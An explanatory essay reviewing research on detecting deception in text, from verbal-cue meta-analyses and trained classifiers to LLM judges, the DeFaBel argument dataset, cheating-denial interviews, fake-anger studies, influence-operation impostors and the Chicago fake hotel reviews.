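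A deeper problem is that most of these theories are about how people describe events. *Indirect and Unconscious Deception Detection*, which defends the value of verbal cues, acknowledges that researchers have studied them mainly in accounts of personal experiences, not in reports of emotions, opinions or attitudes. Someone who fakes anger in a review about a real recall notice doesn't need to invent an event. Reality monitoring and the verifiability approach predict little in this case, because the details in the review may all be true.

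The same cue may also suggest lying in one writer and honesty in another. *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?* cites research in which liars from individualistic cultures used "I" less than honest people did, while liars from collectivistic cultures used it more. Honest people writing in a second language may give short, plain accounts because the language is hard for them. A judge that took simplicity as a sign of lying would wrongly accuse them more often than it would accuse honest native speakers.

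### How much the cues reveal

Any single cue is a weak sign of deception. A 2003 meta-analysis by Bella DePaulo and colleagues examined 158 cues, including facial expressions and gestures, and found that nearly three-quarters had no relationship with deception. The rest may be weaker than they look. According to *Research on Non-verbal Signs of Lies and Deceit*, a later analysis by the psychologist Timothy Luke found that raters had a lot of freedom in how they coded cues and that researchers tended not to report nonsignificant results.

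Lies are easier to detect from several cues combined than from a single cue. In *Lie Detection from Multiple Cues*, Hartwig and Bond (2014) pooled 144 samples, covering 26,866 messages, in which researchers had predicted lies from at least two cues. They estimated that a typical formula from these studies would classify 67.86% of new messages correctly. That accuracy corresponds to a gap of 0.93 standard deviations between lies and truths (a *d*′ of about 0.9), close to what the models in Markowitz and Levine's experiment achieved on hotel reviews.

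This is probably the nearest thing to an estimate of how well a perfect reader could do, but it is not a true upper limit, because it averages formulas that used only the cues researchers chose to measure, and Hartwig and Bond left out machine learning. In the average study, about 62% of the cues came from the words and the rest from faces, voices and general impressions. The formulas also had an advantage over an ordinary reader because researchers had fitted them to many known lies and truths told in the same situation.

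Hartwig and Bond also compared kinds of lie, which matters for performed sincerity. Lies about feelings, attitudes and opinions were about as detectable as lies about facts. The cues' correlations with deception were .56 and .52 respectively, which is not a significant difference. Neither strong emotion nor a strong motive to be believed made a significant difference. Only 23 samples involved lies about feelings, so the comparison could have missed a modest difference.

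One explanation for the lack of an effect is that pressure changes honest people too. A truthful suspect in a police interview also badly wants to be believed. Similarly, an honest customer who fears that readers will suspect a grudge has good reason to write "I have nothing against the owners."

Knowing which verbal cues relate to lying does little to help people tell true accounts from invented ones. Bogaard, Fieweger and Meijer (2026), in *I Told You So!*, asked 246 people how 17 verbal cues relate to lying. Earlier research supported ten of these cues, but participants as a group recognized only two of the ten, coherence and inconsistencies. Each participant then judged eight accounts of a bad experience, half of them invented. Those who knew more about the cues gave true accounts slightly higher credibility ratings (a correlation of .14) but rated the invented ones no differently (.01).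 Judgments did not differ significantly between participants who watched a video, listened to a recording or read a transcript.

These results don't explain why people fail to detect lies. *Why do lie-catchers fail?* (2011), another meta-analysis by Hartwig and Bond, tested whether people rely on the wrong cues or good cues are lacking. Later researchers take it to show that the problem is mostly a lack of good cues, since people's judgments follow real cues fairly well but those cues are faint. If so, better instructions will not help a human or model judge much.

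### Twenty-five years of trained classifiers

Computers can combine far more cues than a person can count. An October 2026 meta-analysis by Loconte and colleagues drew on 289 reports and pooled 3,653 classification models from 97 datasets. The models' average accuracy, adjusted for unequal numbers of lies and truths, was 74.4% (95% confidence interval 71.2% to 77.4%). Earlier meta-analyses had put accuracy at about 55% for single verbal cues measured by word-counting software and about 60% for checkable detail.

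Newer methods have added little. Fairly small language models such as BERT, trained further on labeled lies and truths, scored 3.5 percentage points higher than simple statistical classifiers, while large language models scored 1.2 points lower.

That last figure is weaker evidence about current models than it seems. It comes from 12 reports found in a literature search that ended in March 2025, before most of today's reasoning models existed. The comparison was also uneven, because researchers mostly prompted the large models but trained the other classifiers on labeled examples, often from the same dataset as the test. This training teaches a classifier about lying, but also about any other differences between the truthful and deceptive texts.

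Accuracy was 4.7 points lower on average when models were tested on a different dataset, and only 24% of the models in the review had been tested this way. Some drops were much larger. In earlier work that the review cites, a classifier trained to recognize false opinions did no better than chance on false statements about people's plans.

Loconte and colleagues conclude that accuracy has a ceiling of 70% to 75%. They note that scoring transcripts by hand reaches about 70%, and that interviews designed to make lying harder reach about 71%. The agreement between such different methods is striking, but an average doesn't establish a ceiling, and some classifiers do better on some datasets. The average could also overstate how much lying shows in wording, because only 12.46% of the reports used verified labels, and about a quarter used the hotel reviews, whose honest and fake halves came from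 different sources.

### When the dataset gives the answer away

If travelers wrote the honest hotel reviews and paid writers wrote the fake ones, a classifier would score well by telling the two groups of writers apart, without detecting lies. It would then fail when both kinds of review came from the same site. *Confounds and Overestimations in Fake Review Detection* (2021) controlled for where reviews came from and found that their origin substantially affected accuracy.

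A prompted model is less exposed to this problem. Miah and colleagues argue that a model shown a single review, with no examples, cannot work out how the two halves of the collection differ. It may begin to with as few as ten labeled examples. If they are right, part of trained classifiers' lead over prompted models may come from dataset quirks.

Other collections share the hotel reviews' weakness. Velutharambath and Klinger (2023) combined 14 English-language datasets in *UNIDECOR* and noted that only a few studies had gathered honest and deceptive texts by the same procedure. Classifiers trained on one dataset performed poorly on others, especially on different kinds of text.

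Labels can also be too broad. One of the 14 datasets comes from Mafia, a game in which some players get a secret role that requires deception. Each text contains everything one player wrote during a game, nearly 4,700 words and punctuation marks on average, and has a single label. A text labeled deceptive may therefore include many honest messages.

In opinion datasets, the same people write what they believe and then the opposite. If most of them support gay marriage, most essays against it will be lies, and a classifier could do well by learning which side is unpopular. Testing on topics not in the training data reduces this risk.

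Some writers of texts labeled deceptive may not have been lying. *The Deception Archive as a repository of standardized datasets* (Borgese, Loconte and colleagues, 2026) converted 41 datasets to a common format with two labels, truthful and deceptive. One of them, Hippocorpus, was built to compare stories people remembered with stories they imagined, and the archive labels the imagined stories deceptive. Hartwig and Bond had excluded imagined events unless researchers told participants to present them as real.

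Outsiders often can't check for such problems. Borgese and colleagues looked for 134 datasets and obtained 49. They wrote to 82 researchers whose data was not online, and three supplied it.

### Honest and dishonest arguments about camels

In *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?*, Aswathy Velutharambath, Kai Sassenberg and Roman Klinger try to remove these quirks. They built three collections of arguments called DeFaBel, two in German and one in English. They count a text as deceptive if its writer argues for a claim without believing it, whether or not the claim is true.

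The researchers began with 50 questions about common misconceptions, such as whether eating watermelon seeds causes indigestion, and kept the 30 on which people's beliefs varied most. For the first German collection, participants wrote a persuasive argument for an assigned statement and then reported whether they believed it. This produced 643 deceptive texts and 388 honest ones.

That design had a flaw, because people who argue for a claim may talk themselves into it. A writer who started out lying could then report believing the claim, and the text would get the wrong label. For the other two collections, the researchers therefore recorded beliefs before the writing as well as after it:

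1. Each participant read ten statements, made up of five opposing pairs, and picked the one they believed most strongly.
2. They confirmed that they believed it and explained why.
3. They wrote one argument for that statement and one for its opposite, in random order.

The researchers offered a bonus for convincing arguments (everyone received it) and told participants that the arguments would appear in a public forum. After checks, 968 German texts and 804 English ones remained, half of them deceptive. Each participant contributed both kinds of text on the same topic, so the honest and deceptive halves came from the same people.

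The researchers then measured the usual cues, including length, vocabulary, pronouns, emotion words and sentence complexity. None had a statistically significant correlation with deception in any of the three collections. Some cues did correlate significantly with deception in four older English datasets, but the correlations were weak and sometimes changed direction from one dataset to another. For example, a measure of "authenticity" based on word counts correlated with honesty in opinion essays but with deception in accounts of people's plans.

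However, whether a correlation is significant depends partly on the size of the dataset. With 804 texts, a correlation must exceed about .07 to be significant, and the threshold rises when researchers correct for testing many cues. With the 7,168 texts in the largest older dataset, the threshold before correction is only about .02. The cues in that dataset were about as weak as those in DeFaBel, so its size may explain why some of them were significant. The DeFaBel results therefore rule out strong individual cues but not weak ones.

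The classifiers provide better evidence because they can combine faint cues. Models trained on the older opinion essays reached scores of .7 to .8, even on new topics, but trained models stayed close to chance on DeFaBel.

These scores are F1, which combines the share of a judge's "deceptive" labels that are correct with the share of deceptive texts that the judge finds. The paper usually reports the average of the F1 scores for deceptive and honest texts, so random guessing gives about .50.

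Prompted language models did no better on DeFaBel. Across several prompts, some with examples or instructions to reason first, the best results for GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B mostly fell between .53 and .57. One prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning gave .73, but largely because the model labeled everything deceptive, which on a balanced set gives an F1 of .67 for the deceptive class. The larger models GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B did not do substantially better.

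Four arguments about camels show how hard the models' task was. A camel's hump stores fat, not water. Mistral labeled all four truthful.

| The writer argued that humps store | The writer believed they store | Correct label | Mistral's reason for "truthful" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fat | Fat | Honest | The information is accurate |
| Water | Fat | Deceptive | The writer states a fact and corrects a misconception |
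| Water | Water | Honest | The explanation is accurate and debunks a misconception |
| Fat | Water | Deceptive | The information is correct |

The second and fourth writers were both lying, although the fourth writer's claims about camels were true. The fourth wrote that camels keep water in their blood and that a hump shrinks only when the camel uses up its fat, but believed the opposite. The second called the belief about fat "a common misconception", the same phrase the honest first writer used for the belief about water. Neither text contains an obvious sign that its writer was lying.

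Mistral did not check the facts consistently. It accepted both the claim that camel humps store water and the claim that they store fat, and each time described the writer as correcting other people's mistakes. The prompt said that intention mattered more than accuracy, but Mistral's explanations mostly repeated the writer's claim as fact.

### How one model explained its mistakes

The researchers also studied Mistral's errors across DeFaBel and the four older datasets. The model had given a short reason for each verdict. They grouped similar reasons by computer and named the groups by hand.

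When Mistral labeled a lie in the opinion essays or DeFaBel as honest, the reasons it gave often included the writer's personal beliefs and values, along with an honest tone, expressed emotion and a coherent story. It treated a statement of conviction as evidence that the writer held it. An honest tone was an especially common reason for accepting lies in accounts of people's plans, where the model had no facts to check. When Mistral labeled an honest text as deceptive, its most common reason was that the text misrepresented facts or science.

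These reasons for accepting lies are the most direct evidence on performed sincerity. The heater review expresses emotion with "never been so disgusted" and conviction with "I just think people deserve to know." A judge that treats such phrases as evidence of honesty will favor whoever writes them most convincingly.

However, this evidence is incomplete because the researchers analyzed only the reasons given for wrong verdicts. Mistral called most texts truthful, and it may have cited an honest tone just as often when it was right. If so, those reasons would be what the model writes whenever it accepts a text, and they would not explain why it missed these lies. A stronger test would be to add or remove the emotional phrases and check whether the verdict changes.

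The models were also small or dated from 2024, so DeFaBel does not show how current reasoning models would do. ChatGPT 5.6 Sol's result on the Miami statements suggests that newer models may find more where a signal exists, though they could not find one in texts that contain none.

Velutharambath and colleagues give two further limitations. The stakes were low, since participants faced no penalty for being caught. The texts were also persuasive arguments, which may hide deception unusually well because honest and dishonest writers alike select points in favor of a claim and state them confidently. One could add that participants were arguing a side on request, which is closer to a debating exercise than to most lies, and that few people have strong feelings about topics such as camels.

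The results from DeFaBel and the Miami statements therefore don't contradict each other. The Miami speakers' real feelings about people seem to have shown in their words, but someone arguing about humps has little feeling to reveal. The DeFaBel classifiers also judged each text alone, whereas philosophybear's best results came from comparing several statements by the same speaker. DeFaBel's paired arguments would allow a similar comparison.

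### Rewriting lies as truths, and truths as lies

In *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models*, Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues (2026) studied deceptive style by asking people and a language model to rewrite statements so that lies read as true or truths read as lies, without changing their meaning. The model was Llama 3.3, which had done better at the task than Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.

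The people and models had to fool a ModernBERT classifier rather than a person or an LLM judge. The researchers had trained it on Hippocorpus, the collection of remembered and imagined stories, and it was right 78% of the time. The researchers used only statements that it had classified correctly with at least 80% confidence. Each person or model had up to ten attempts and received the classifier's verdict and confidence after each one. The final analysis covered 501 rewriting sequences, 223 by people and 278 by Llama.

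| | Lies that came to read as true | Truths that came to read as false |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 | 90.6% | 4.2% |
| People | 52.7% | 52.2% |

The human figures show that people reversed a confident verdict about half the time, in either direction, not that they were guessing. Llama almost always succeeded in one direction and almost always failed in the other.

Part of Llama's success came from paraphrasing alone. When the researchers' prompt asked only for a paraphrase and didn't mention deception, 35.4% of the lies came to read as true on the first attempt, compared with 53.8% when the prompt asked Llama to make them sound true. Asking it to make truths sound false didn't help, since none came to read as false on the first attempt, compared with 0.8% after plain paraphrasing.

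Something about Llama's ordinary prose may have led this classifier to rate it as truthful. A less likely explanation is that the researchers had picked statements with extreme scores, which tend to become less extreme after any change. That should have affected truths as well as lies, but the truths' scores hardly changed.

When people reworded a lie to sound true, they raised its score on a measure based on reality monitoring and used fewer words about thinking. They did the reverse when they reworded a truth to sound false. Llama generally made larger changes, but it raised the score and used fewer words about thinking for both goals.

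Pfründer and colleagues conclude that people have a working idea of what lies sound like, even if they can't describe it, but that the model has no such idea and sounds truthful by default. They suggest that training models to be helpful and honest may be the cause, because that training presents deception mainly as false content. Their experiment did not test this explanation.

The conclusion about people seems at odds with the survey by Bogaard and colleagues, whose participants recognized few of the valid cues. People may know more about these cues than they can report. They may also have learned what this classifier responded to, since they saw its score after every attempt, although Pfründer and colleagues think the pattern of changes makes that unlikely. Pfründer and colleagues also removed 70 human sequences, nearly a quarter of those remaining at that stage, because the rewritten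 versions had drifted furthest from the original story. They removed none of Llama's for this reason.

The claim about the model is also too broad. Because of how Hippocorpus was labeled, a "lie" in this experiment was an imagined story. Llama's failure shows that it could not make a remembered event read as imagined to one classifier. This does not show that Llama lacks any grasp of deceptive style, and it is even weaker evidence about faked anger or false denials of hostility. In philosophybear's experiment, a different small model's activations separated lies from truths about liking and disliking people. A model could represent such a difference without being able to use it when it writes.

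Writing a convincing lie does not require the same ability as recognizing one. Llama did not judge any statements in this experiment, so its tendency to write truthful-sounding prose is at most indirectly related to the truth bias of LLM judges.

The classifier had originally scored every selected truth as more honest than every selected lie, an AUC of 1. After rewriting by people, the AUC was 0.59, close to the 0.5 of random guessing. After rewriting by Llama, it was 0.77, even though the classifier now caught only 9% of the lies. Llama had moved most of the lies past the threshold, but they still tended to score below the truths. A stricter threshold would have caught some of them again, but would also have misclassified more truths as lies.

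That remedy would work less well if only liars rewrote their texts. In the experiment, the classifier had to separate rewritten lies from rewritten truths. The experiment did not measure how well it could separate rewritten lies from honest complaints that nobody had rewritten, which is the mix a moderator would see.

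## Denials, anger and false identities

If a rival wrote the heater review, the writer is faking anger, falsely denying a grudge and lying about having been a customer for eleven years. Psychologists and communication researchers have studied false denials and displays of emotion where much more was at stake than in a hotel review, though mostly with human judges.

### Denying an accusation

Timothy Levine's laboratory at Michigan State University found a way to record false denials without telling anyone to lie. In the experiment, as described in the National Communication Association's *To Catch a Liar* (2009), a participant plays a ten-question trivia game for cash with a partner who secretly works for the researchers. The questions are hard, and the experimenter takes away money for each one the players miss. Partway through, the experimenter leaves for a supposed emergency, and the answers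 are in a folder within reach. The partner suggests cheating but backs off if the participant objects. An interviewer then questions the two separately and usually asks whether they cheated.

The partner knows what happened, so the researchers can verify who cheated. Participants choose whether to cheat and whether to lie about it. Honest participants also badly want the interviewer to believe them, since cheating in federally funded research could get them into serious trouble. About a third of the cheaters confess and the rest deny it, so the researchers have false denials from cheaters and true denials of the same offense from honest participants.

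Observers' accuracy depends heavily on what the interviewer asks. When the follow-up question was "Why should I believe you?", observers were right 50% of the time or less, apparently because honest people had no ready answer and looked guilty. Accuracy rose to 70% when the interviewer asked what the partner was going to say, which only the honest people knew. Levine, Blair and Clare (2014), in *Diagnostic Utility*, later moved accuracy between 32% and 73% by changing the questions. In two of their six experiments, the questioning lowered federal investigators' accuracy below chance, but not students'.

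Accuracy was even higher in some of these interviews, but this reflects the interviewers' skill at getting confessions. Jarrett (2014), in *Decades of lie detection research has been unrealistic*, describes an experiment in which five US federal agents questioned 89 students, 40 of whom had been involved in cheating. The agents obtained confessions in 34 of those 40 cases, with no false confessions. Students who watched the recordings were right 93.6% of the time. But an observer who simply believed everyone, including those who confessed, would have been right in 83 of the 89 cases (93.3%) without detecting a single false denial. Across 485 participants in various versions of the experiment, Levine found that honest confessions were frequent and false ones were not.

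A model that reads a finished text can't question the writer, which is the method that works best here. It may also lack the background needed to make sense of an answer. *Content, context, cues, and demeanor in deception detection* (Levine, 2022) distinguishes cues, which an observer can count, from content, which is what the words mean in their situation. For example, the number of details in a statement is a cue, while whether those details fit the other known facts is a matter of content. Levine advises interviewers to ignore cues and general demeanor, investigate first and then ask questions whose answers they can check. An interviewer checking the heater review would ask which heater the writer bought and when, then compare the answer with the shop's records.

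In *The language of truthful and deceptive denials and confessions*, Ali and Levine (2008) used word-counting software to analyze transcripts from a cheating experiment. Liars expressed fewer negative emotions than honest participants, used fewer modal verbs (such as "could" and "must") and spoke longer. These results conflicted with earlier findings, and Ali and Levine concluded that such cues probably don't carry over from one situation to another.

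### A model that distrusted most denials

In *The (in)efficacy of AI personas in deception detection experiments*, Markowitz and Levine (2025) report 12 studies in which they gave recordings of this kind to Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small language model from 2024. They varied the topic, the recording length, the share of liars and the persona the prompt told the model to adopt. According to Higley (2025), in *Can AI tell when someone's lying?*, the model worked from video or audio, so these are not tests of text alone.

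The model classified more than three-quarters of the people recorded answering questions about cheating as liars. It classified 71.7% of the statements people made about their friends as true. The table compares the friend statements with one study of short interviews about cheating. Where the published accounts omit figures, the table gives estimates based on the assumption that half the statements in each set were honest.

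| | Judged honest | Accuracy | Truths right | Lies right | *d*′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short cheating interviews | 17% | 52.7% | 19.5% | 85.8% | 0.2 |
| Statements about friends | 71.7% | 57.7% | 79% | 36% | 0.5 |

The model could barely tell honest people from liars on either topic. Its threshold for calling someone a liar changed between topics far more than its ability to tell the two groups apart. A moderator would find the model too trusting if they tested it only on friendly material, and too suspicious if they tested it only on denials.

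The model did worse on longer interviews. Cohen's *Can AI detect when a person is lying* reports that it scored about 42.7% on them, while people exceed 70%. With a realistic share of liars, the model's accuracy fell to 15.9%. Overall accuracy is a weighted average of accuracy on truths and accuracy on lies, so if the model did better on lies than on truths, as it did in the short interviews, it must have judged fewer than 16% of the honest interviewees to be truthful.

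To see how this happens, suppose a judge with similar scores correctly identifies 9% of truths and 76% of lies. With equal numbers of honest people and liars, its accuracy is 42.5%. If only one interviewee in ten is lying, its accuracy is 0.9 × 9% + 0.1 × 76%, or 15.7%. This judge accuses 91% of honest people but only 76% of liars, so an accusation is very weak evidence of honesty. A strict threshold alone cannot produce that pattern. Something about the honest interviewees would have to make them look more suspicious to the judge than the liars, much as "Why should I believe you?" made honest people look guilty to human observers.

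A preprint of the paper describes "a strong guilt bias in transgression denials". The topic may set the direction of the error because, in the terms of truth-default theory, a question about cheating is itself an accusation and so triggers suspicion. Another possible explanation is that in the stories and news reports a model learns from, people who deny wrongdoing under questioning often turn out to be guilty. The experiments did not test either explanation. According to Cohen, telling the model to act as a federal investigator or a student changed how trusting it was but did not meaningfully improve its accuracy.

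Newer models may behave differently, and a transcript may not trigger the same suspicion as a recording. The result still matters for anyone who plans to use a model to handle appeals. A site that removes a review and asks the writer to respond will mostly receive denials, from both honest and dishonest writers. A model that judged too many of the reviews honest could then mistake honest denials for lies.

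"I have nothing against the owners" is slightly different, because nobody had accused the reviewer of anything. The cheating interviews contain only answers to a question. It is still unknown whether models treat a volunteered denial as reassuring or suspicious.

### Anger when accused

*Anger Damns the Innocent* (DeCelles, Adams and colleagues, 2021) showed in six studies that people who are falsely accused tend to be angry about it, and that observers tend to hold the anger against them.

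Researchers writing for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology describe studies of how observers judge an accused person's anger. In one, almost 2,000 people watched clips from a television courtroom show and rated how angry and how guilty the accused seemed. The angrier someone seemed, the guiltier they seemed, even after the researchers accounted for demographics and the type of offense. In another study, participants read about a fictional man accused of armed robbery who responded calmly, with irritation or with anger, or stayed silent. They considered him guiltier when he was irritated or angry than when he was calm, and guiltiest when he was silent. Anger made him seem guiltier because it made him seem less trustworthy and less authentic. A group of 136 professionals, including fraud investigators and auditors, also took anger as a sign of guilt.

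To find out whether the observers were right, the researchers gave people either an easy editing task (capitalizing the first and last letters of paragraphs) or a hard one (finding and deleting adverbs). They then accused everyone of not following the instructions and threatened to withhold a $2 bonus. People with the easy task had mostly done it properly, so the accusation was usually false, and they reported more anger than people with the hard task. The result held when the researchers grouped participants by how well they had done. People who recalled being falsely accused in their own lives also reported having been angrier than people who recalled an accusation they deserved.

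So anger can be a sign of innocence, at least when nobody has much reason to fake it. The accuracy studies measured how angry people said they were or had been, not how angry they looked or sounded to someone else. DeCelles and colleagues acknowledge that guilty people may act offended on purpose. They saw no evidence of this in their studies, but a $2 bonus gives people little reason to pretend.

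Even a modest amount of faking could make anger useless as a cue. Suppose that 60% of innocent people and 30% of guilty people respond angrily to an accusation. Anger is then some evidence of innocence, but guilty people have a reason to fake it if they know that the judge treats it that way. If half of the guilty people who would have stayed calm learn to fake anger, 65% of guilty people will respond angrily, and anger will be slight evidence of guilt.

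These studies concern anger in the accused, but in the heater review the angry person is the accuser. The results apply more directly to a shop owner who posts a furious reply. A model that read anger as people do would count that reply against the owner, even though the owner might be furious because the review is false. Models may also make the opposite mistake with the reviewer, since in the explanations that Miah and colleagues collected, they often took strong emotion as a sign of honesty. A model that made both mistakes would side with an angry reviewer against an angry owner, even if the owner was innocent.

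No published test appears to have examined whether a language model can tell real anger from feigned anger. *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?* comes closest to measuring whether anger in text is related to lying. In five collections of honest and deceptive texts, the correlation between deception and the use of anger words ranged from −.05 to .02, and none was marked as significant. This is weak evidence about performed anger, though, because the writers had little to be angry about and were not told to seem angry. Counting words would also miss the anger in "They KNEW", which comes from the capital letters.

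### Pleas for missing relatives

Researchers have studied high-stakes feigned emotion in televised appeals by people whose relatives are missing, some of whom later turn out to have killed the relative. In *Cry Me a River*, ten Brinke and Porter (2012) collected 78 appeals. Courts later convicted the speakers in 35 of them of involvement in the death, based on strong evidence such as DNA, the victim's blood or a confession. The labels are therefore much more reliable than in most studies of feigned emotion, but they do not establish exactly what a killer felt, since someone can kill a relative and also grieve.

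The percentages of positive and negative emotion words did not differ significantly between honest pleaders and the killers who made deceptive appeals, either across whole appeals or in the direct request for help. In that request, 10 of the 26 honest pleaders used at least one negative emotion word, compared with 3 of the 26 deceptive ones. This is consistent with Ali and Levine's finding that liars expressed fewer negative emotions, but the samples are small. Coders saw anger in the upper face of 11 honest pleaders and 6 deceptive ones, but it was not among the significant predictors.

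The verbal difference that did stand out was in tentative words such as "maybe" and "guess". They made up about 14% of deceptive direct appeals and 5% of honest ones. Deceptive appeals were also much shorter, averaging 22 words, while honest ones averaged more than 45. By rough arithmetic, then, a typical appeal of either kind contained two or three tentative words, and much of the difference in percentages may come from length. (Ali and Levine had found that liars spoke longer, so length is no more dependable as a sign of lying than the other cues.)

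A formula that combined an appeal's length and tentative words with two facial expressions sorted 90.4% of the direct appeals correctly. Ten Brinke and Porter fitted the formula to the same 52 appeals, so the figure probably overstates its accuracy on new ones. A language model given only a transcript would also lack the facial expressions the formula used.

*High Stakes Lies* (Wright Whelan, Wagstaff and Wheatcroft, 2013) bears more directly on moral outrage. It compares 16 honest and 16 deceptive appeals. Honest pleaders referred more often to norms of emotion or behavior, with remarks such as "how could anybody do this" and "any parent knows how we feel". Eleven of them expressed love or praise for their relative, compared with five of the deceptive pleaders. Where no body had been found, honest pleaders also expressed more hope of finding the person alive. Deceptive pleaders used vague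 or minimizing language more often.

This is the best evidence in any of these studies that real indignation might read differently from staged indignation, but it is fragile. The researchers noticed the references to norms while examining the appeals and then tested the idea on the same appeals, which makes a positive result more likely. They describe only their second coder, who checked a quarter of the appeals, as not knowing which were honest. Their combination of six verbal and nonverbal cues classified 78% of the appeals correctly, but the researchers had chosen those cues because the cues worked on these same 32 people. There are few such cases, so ten Brinke and Porter may have used some of the same appeals.

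False pleaders are also unusual in having to express hope of finding a relative they know is dead, or love for a relative they killed. The heater reviewer only has to imagine the anger any parent would feel about a dangerous heater, and "they sold them to families anyway" refers to a norm and takes no effort to write.

Human judges may not lose much accuracy by working from text in cases like these. In *Video killed the radio star?*, Evanoff, Porter and Black (2014) compared ways of presenting high-stakes emotional lies and found no significant difference in overall accuracy between video and transcripts. The studies of pleas predate today's language models, but it would be simple to test a current model on the transcripts. Many of the cases were heavily reported, however, so a model might recognize the pleader and remember the verdict.

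### "I was only joking"

A writer can also deny a message after sending it. Suppose the shop's lawyer writes to the reviewer, who replies that the review was obviously a joke. The reviewer is claiming never to have made the accusation, rather than withdrawing it, because people who are openly joking don't commit themselves to the truth of what they say.

The defense is credible only if the pretense was open at the time. Evidence of that includes an absurd exaggeration or other deliberate clue in the original, first readers who responded as if to a joke, an explanation from the writer before anyone objected, and a point to the joke that a reader can identify. The heater review lacks most of this evidence. Its accusation is plausible, nothing in it is funny, and the writer called it a joke only after the lawyer's letter arrived.

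At a press briefing in April 2020, President Trump suggested that injecting disinfectant might help against COVID-19. The next day, after doctors and manufacturers had warned people not to try it, he said he had asked the question sarcastically. But at the briefing he had put the idea to his officials as something worth checking, which fits a sincere question better than a sarcastic one.

"Just kidding" or a winking emoji after an insult is limited evidence that the writer was joking, because the writer may mean the insult and want an excuse ready. The marker shows that the writer foresaw an objection. On sites that allow editing, the writer can also add it later, so a judge would need the edit history to know whether the first readers saw it.

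A moderator can avoid some of this difficulty by judging public commitments instead of private beliefs, as some designers of software agents chose to do. The moderator would then ask what a reasonable reader would take the writer to have claimed. Because that question is about readers, annotators' impressions would be sound labels, and an LLM judge could be scored fairly against them. But the judge would be deciding what the writer is responsible for, and it could give the same verdict to a clumsy joker and a liar with an excuse.

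### Posing as a member of the group

False-flag denial often depends on a false identity. The best-documented cases come from influence operations, in which an organization runs accounts under invented names to affect public opinion. According to a US indictment of February 2018, employees of the Internet Research Agency, a company in St. Petersburg, posed as Americans on social media. They ran accounts and pages such as "Blacktivist", "United Muslims of America" and "Tennessee GOP", which they falsely presented as a state political party's account and which gained more than 100,000 followers. Some posts that appeared to come from Black or Muslim Americans urged members of those groups not to vote, or to vote for a minor candidate. The indictment also quotes one employee telling a relative that Americans had believed their own people wrote the posts.

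Much of the evidence in the indictment came from outside the posts. The company had rented servers in the United States to hide where its staff were working, used stolen identities to open payment accounts and left internal messages about the work. A model judging from a single post whether its author is who they claim to be has none of this evidence.

The wording can still contain clues, such as errors typical of Russian speakers writing in English or slang that members of the group don't use, but these would also count against genuine members who learned English as adults. If an impostor copies a real member's post word for word, even the perfect reader from the previous section could only guess which post was the impostor's.

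An account's history gives a judge more evidence than a single post. A supposed lifelong Tennessean may have posted in Russian two years earlier, or may change home towns between posts. Some of this evidence is text, so a language model could find it if given the whole history. Coordination is visible only across accounts, for example when forty of them post the same sentence within a few minutes. The sentence might be harmless and even true, and each account might look ordinary on its own. A model shown the accounts one at a time would miss the coordination, which a simple text-matching program could find by comparing them.

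This makes it easy to misread a high score on accounts from a disclosed operation. If a model receives posting times and links between accounts along with the posts, it may succeed without recognizing a false identity in the writing. Even with only the posts, it could tell the accounts apart by topic if the impostors mostly discussed an election and the genuine users discussed other topics.

A fairer test would match each false account with real members of the same community who wrote about the same subjects in the same months. It would score the model on single posts, then on full posting histories, and then with information about other accounts, to show how much each addition helps. It would also use an operation that was not in the model's training data. The Internet Research Agency's posts have been public for years, so a model that identifies "Blacktivist" as false may be reproducing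 news coverage it was trained on.

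## Fake reviews

Reviews became the standard material for testing lie detection in text because the writer of a fake one pretends both to have had an experience and to have a feeling about it. Reviews are also short and plentiful, and the star rating shows which feeling the writer wants to display. The motive for faking them is clear, since a business can gain by praising itself or criticizing a rival.

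A fake review may come from someone who never used the product, someone who used it but is lying about their opinion, or someone who asked a chatbot to write the text. Studies that report very different detection accuracy have often tested different kinds of fake reviews.

### The Chicago hotel reviews

Early researchers had no reliable supply of fake reviews. Some treated duplicate reviews as fake, but this missed fakes that weren't copied. For *Finding Deceptive Opinion Spam by Any Stretch of the Imagination* (2011), Ott, Choi and colleagues hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and paid them one dollar each to write a favorable review of a Chicago hotel. The researchers asked them to imagine that they worked in the hotel's marketing department and that their boss wanted a realistic review that seemed to come from a customer. Each worker could write only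 one review, and the researchers collected 20 for each of 20 hotels.

For the honest half, they started with all 6,977 TripAdvisor reviews of the same hotels. They kept only five-star reviews in English of at least 150 characters, and dropped those by first-time reviewers, who seemed more likely to be spammers. From the 2,124 reviews left, they chose 400 of similar length to the fakes. The researchers knew the other half was fake, but they only presumed this half was honest, because nobody checked that the reviewers had stayed at the hotels.

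*Negative Deceptive Opinion Spam* (Ott, Cardie and Hancock, 2013) added fake complaints of the kind a business might use to slander a competitor. This second collection pairs 400 fake reviews written for pay with 400 one- and two-star reviews from several websites. It is closer to the heater review, although the paid writers weren't really competing with the hotels.

Three students who judged 160 of the favorable reviews were right 62%, 57% and 53% of the time. All three judged too many reviews genuine, and one called fewer than 12% fake. *Deception detection in text and its relation to the cultural dimension* (2021) reports that people were slightly more accurate on the complaints, at 61%, than on the favorable reviews, at an average of 57%. The best trained classifier, which counted words, word pairs and psychological categories of words, correctly classified 89.8% of the favorable reviews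 of hotels that were not in its training data.

The words most useful to the classifier suggest how it did this. Honest reviewers wrote more about the "floor", the "bathroom" and the "location", and used more dollar signs. The paid writers, who had seen only a hotel's name and website, wrote "Chicago", "luxury", "vacation" and "my husband". They also used more positive emotion words than people who had given the same hotels five stars, so they seem to have exaggerated the feeling they were paid to express. They used "I" more often too, contrary to the idea that liars distance themselves from their words. Ott and colleagues suggest that the fake reviewers were trying to emphasize their presence at the hotel.

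### What the classifier had learned

The paid workers and the TripAdvisor users came from different websites, and presumably only the TripAdvisor users had seen the rooms, so the classifier could have scored well without detecting lies.

To measure how much such differences matter, *Confounds and Overestimations in Fake Review Detection* collected smartphone reviews from 1,169 people. Phone owners reviewed the phones they liked most and least, either honestly or by claiming the opposite of their real opinion. Other participants reviewed phones they had never owned. The researchers then added Amazon reviews from verified buyers and trained classifiers on different combinations of these reviews. Fewer than half of the Amazon reviews covered the same phones, and most of the rest covered other models from the same brands.

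| How the honest and fake reviews differed | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Honesty only | 60–70% |
| Honesty and ownership of the phone | 66–74% |
| Honesty and where the reviews came from | 84–87% |
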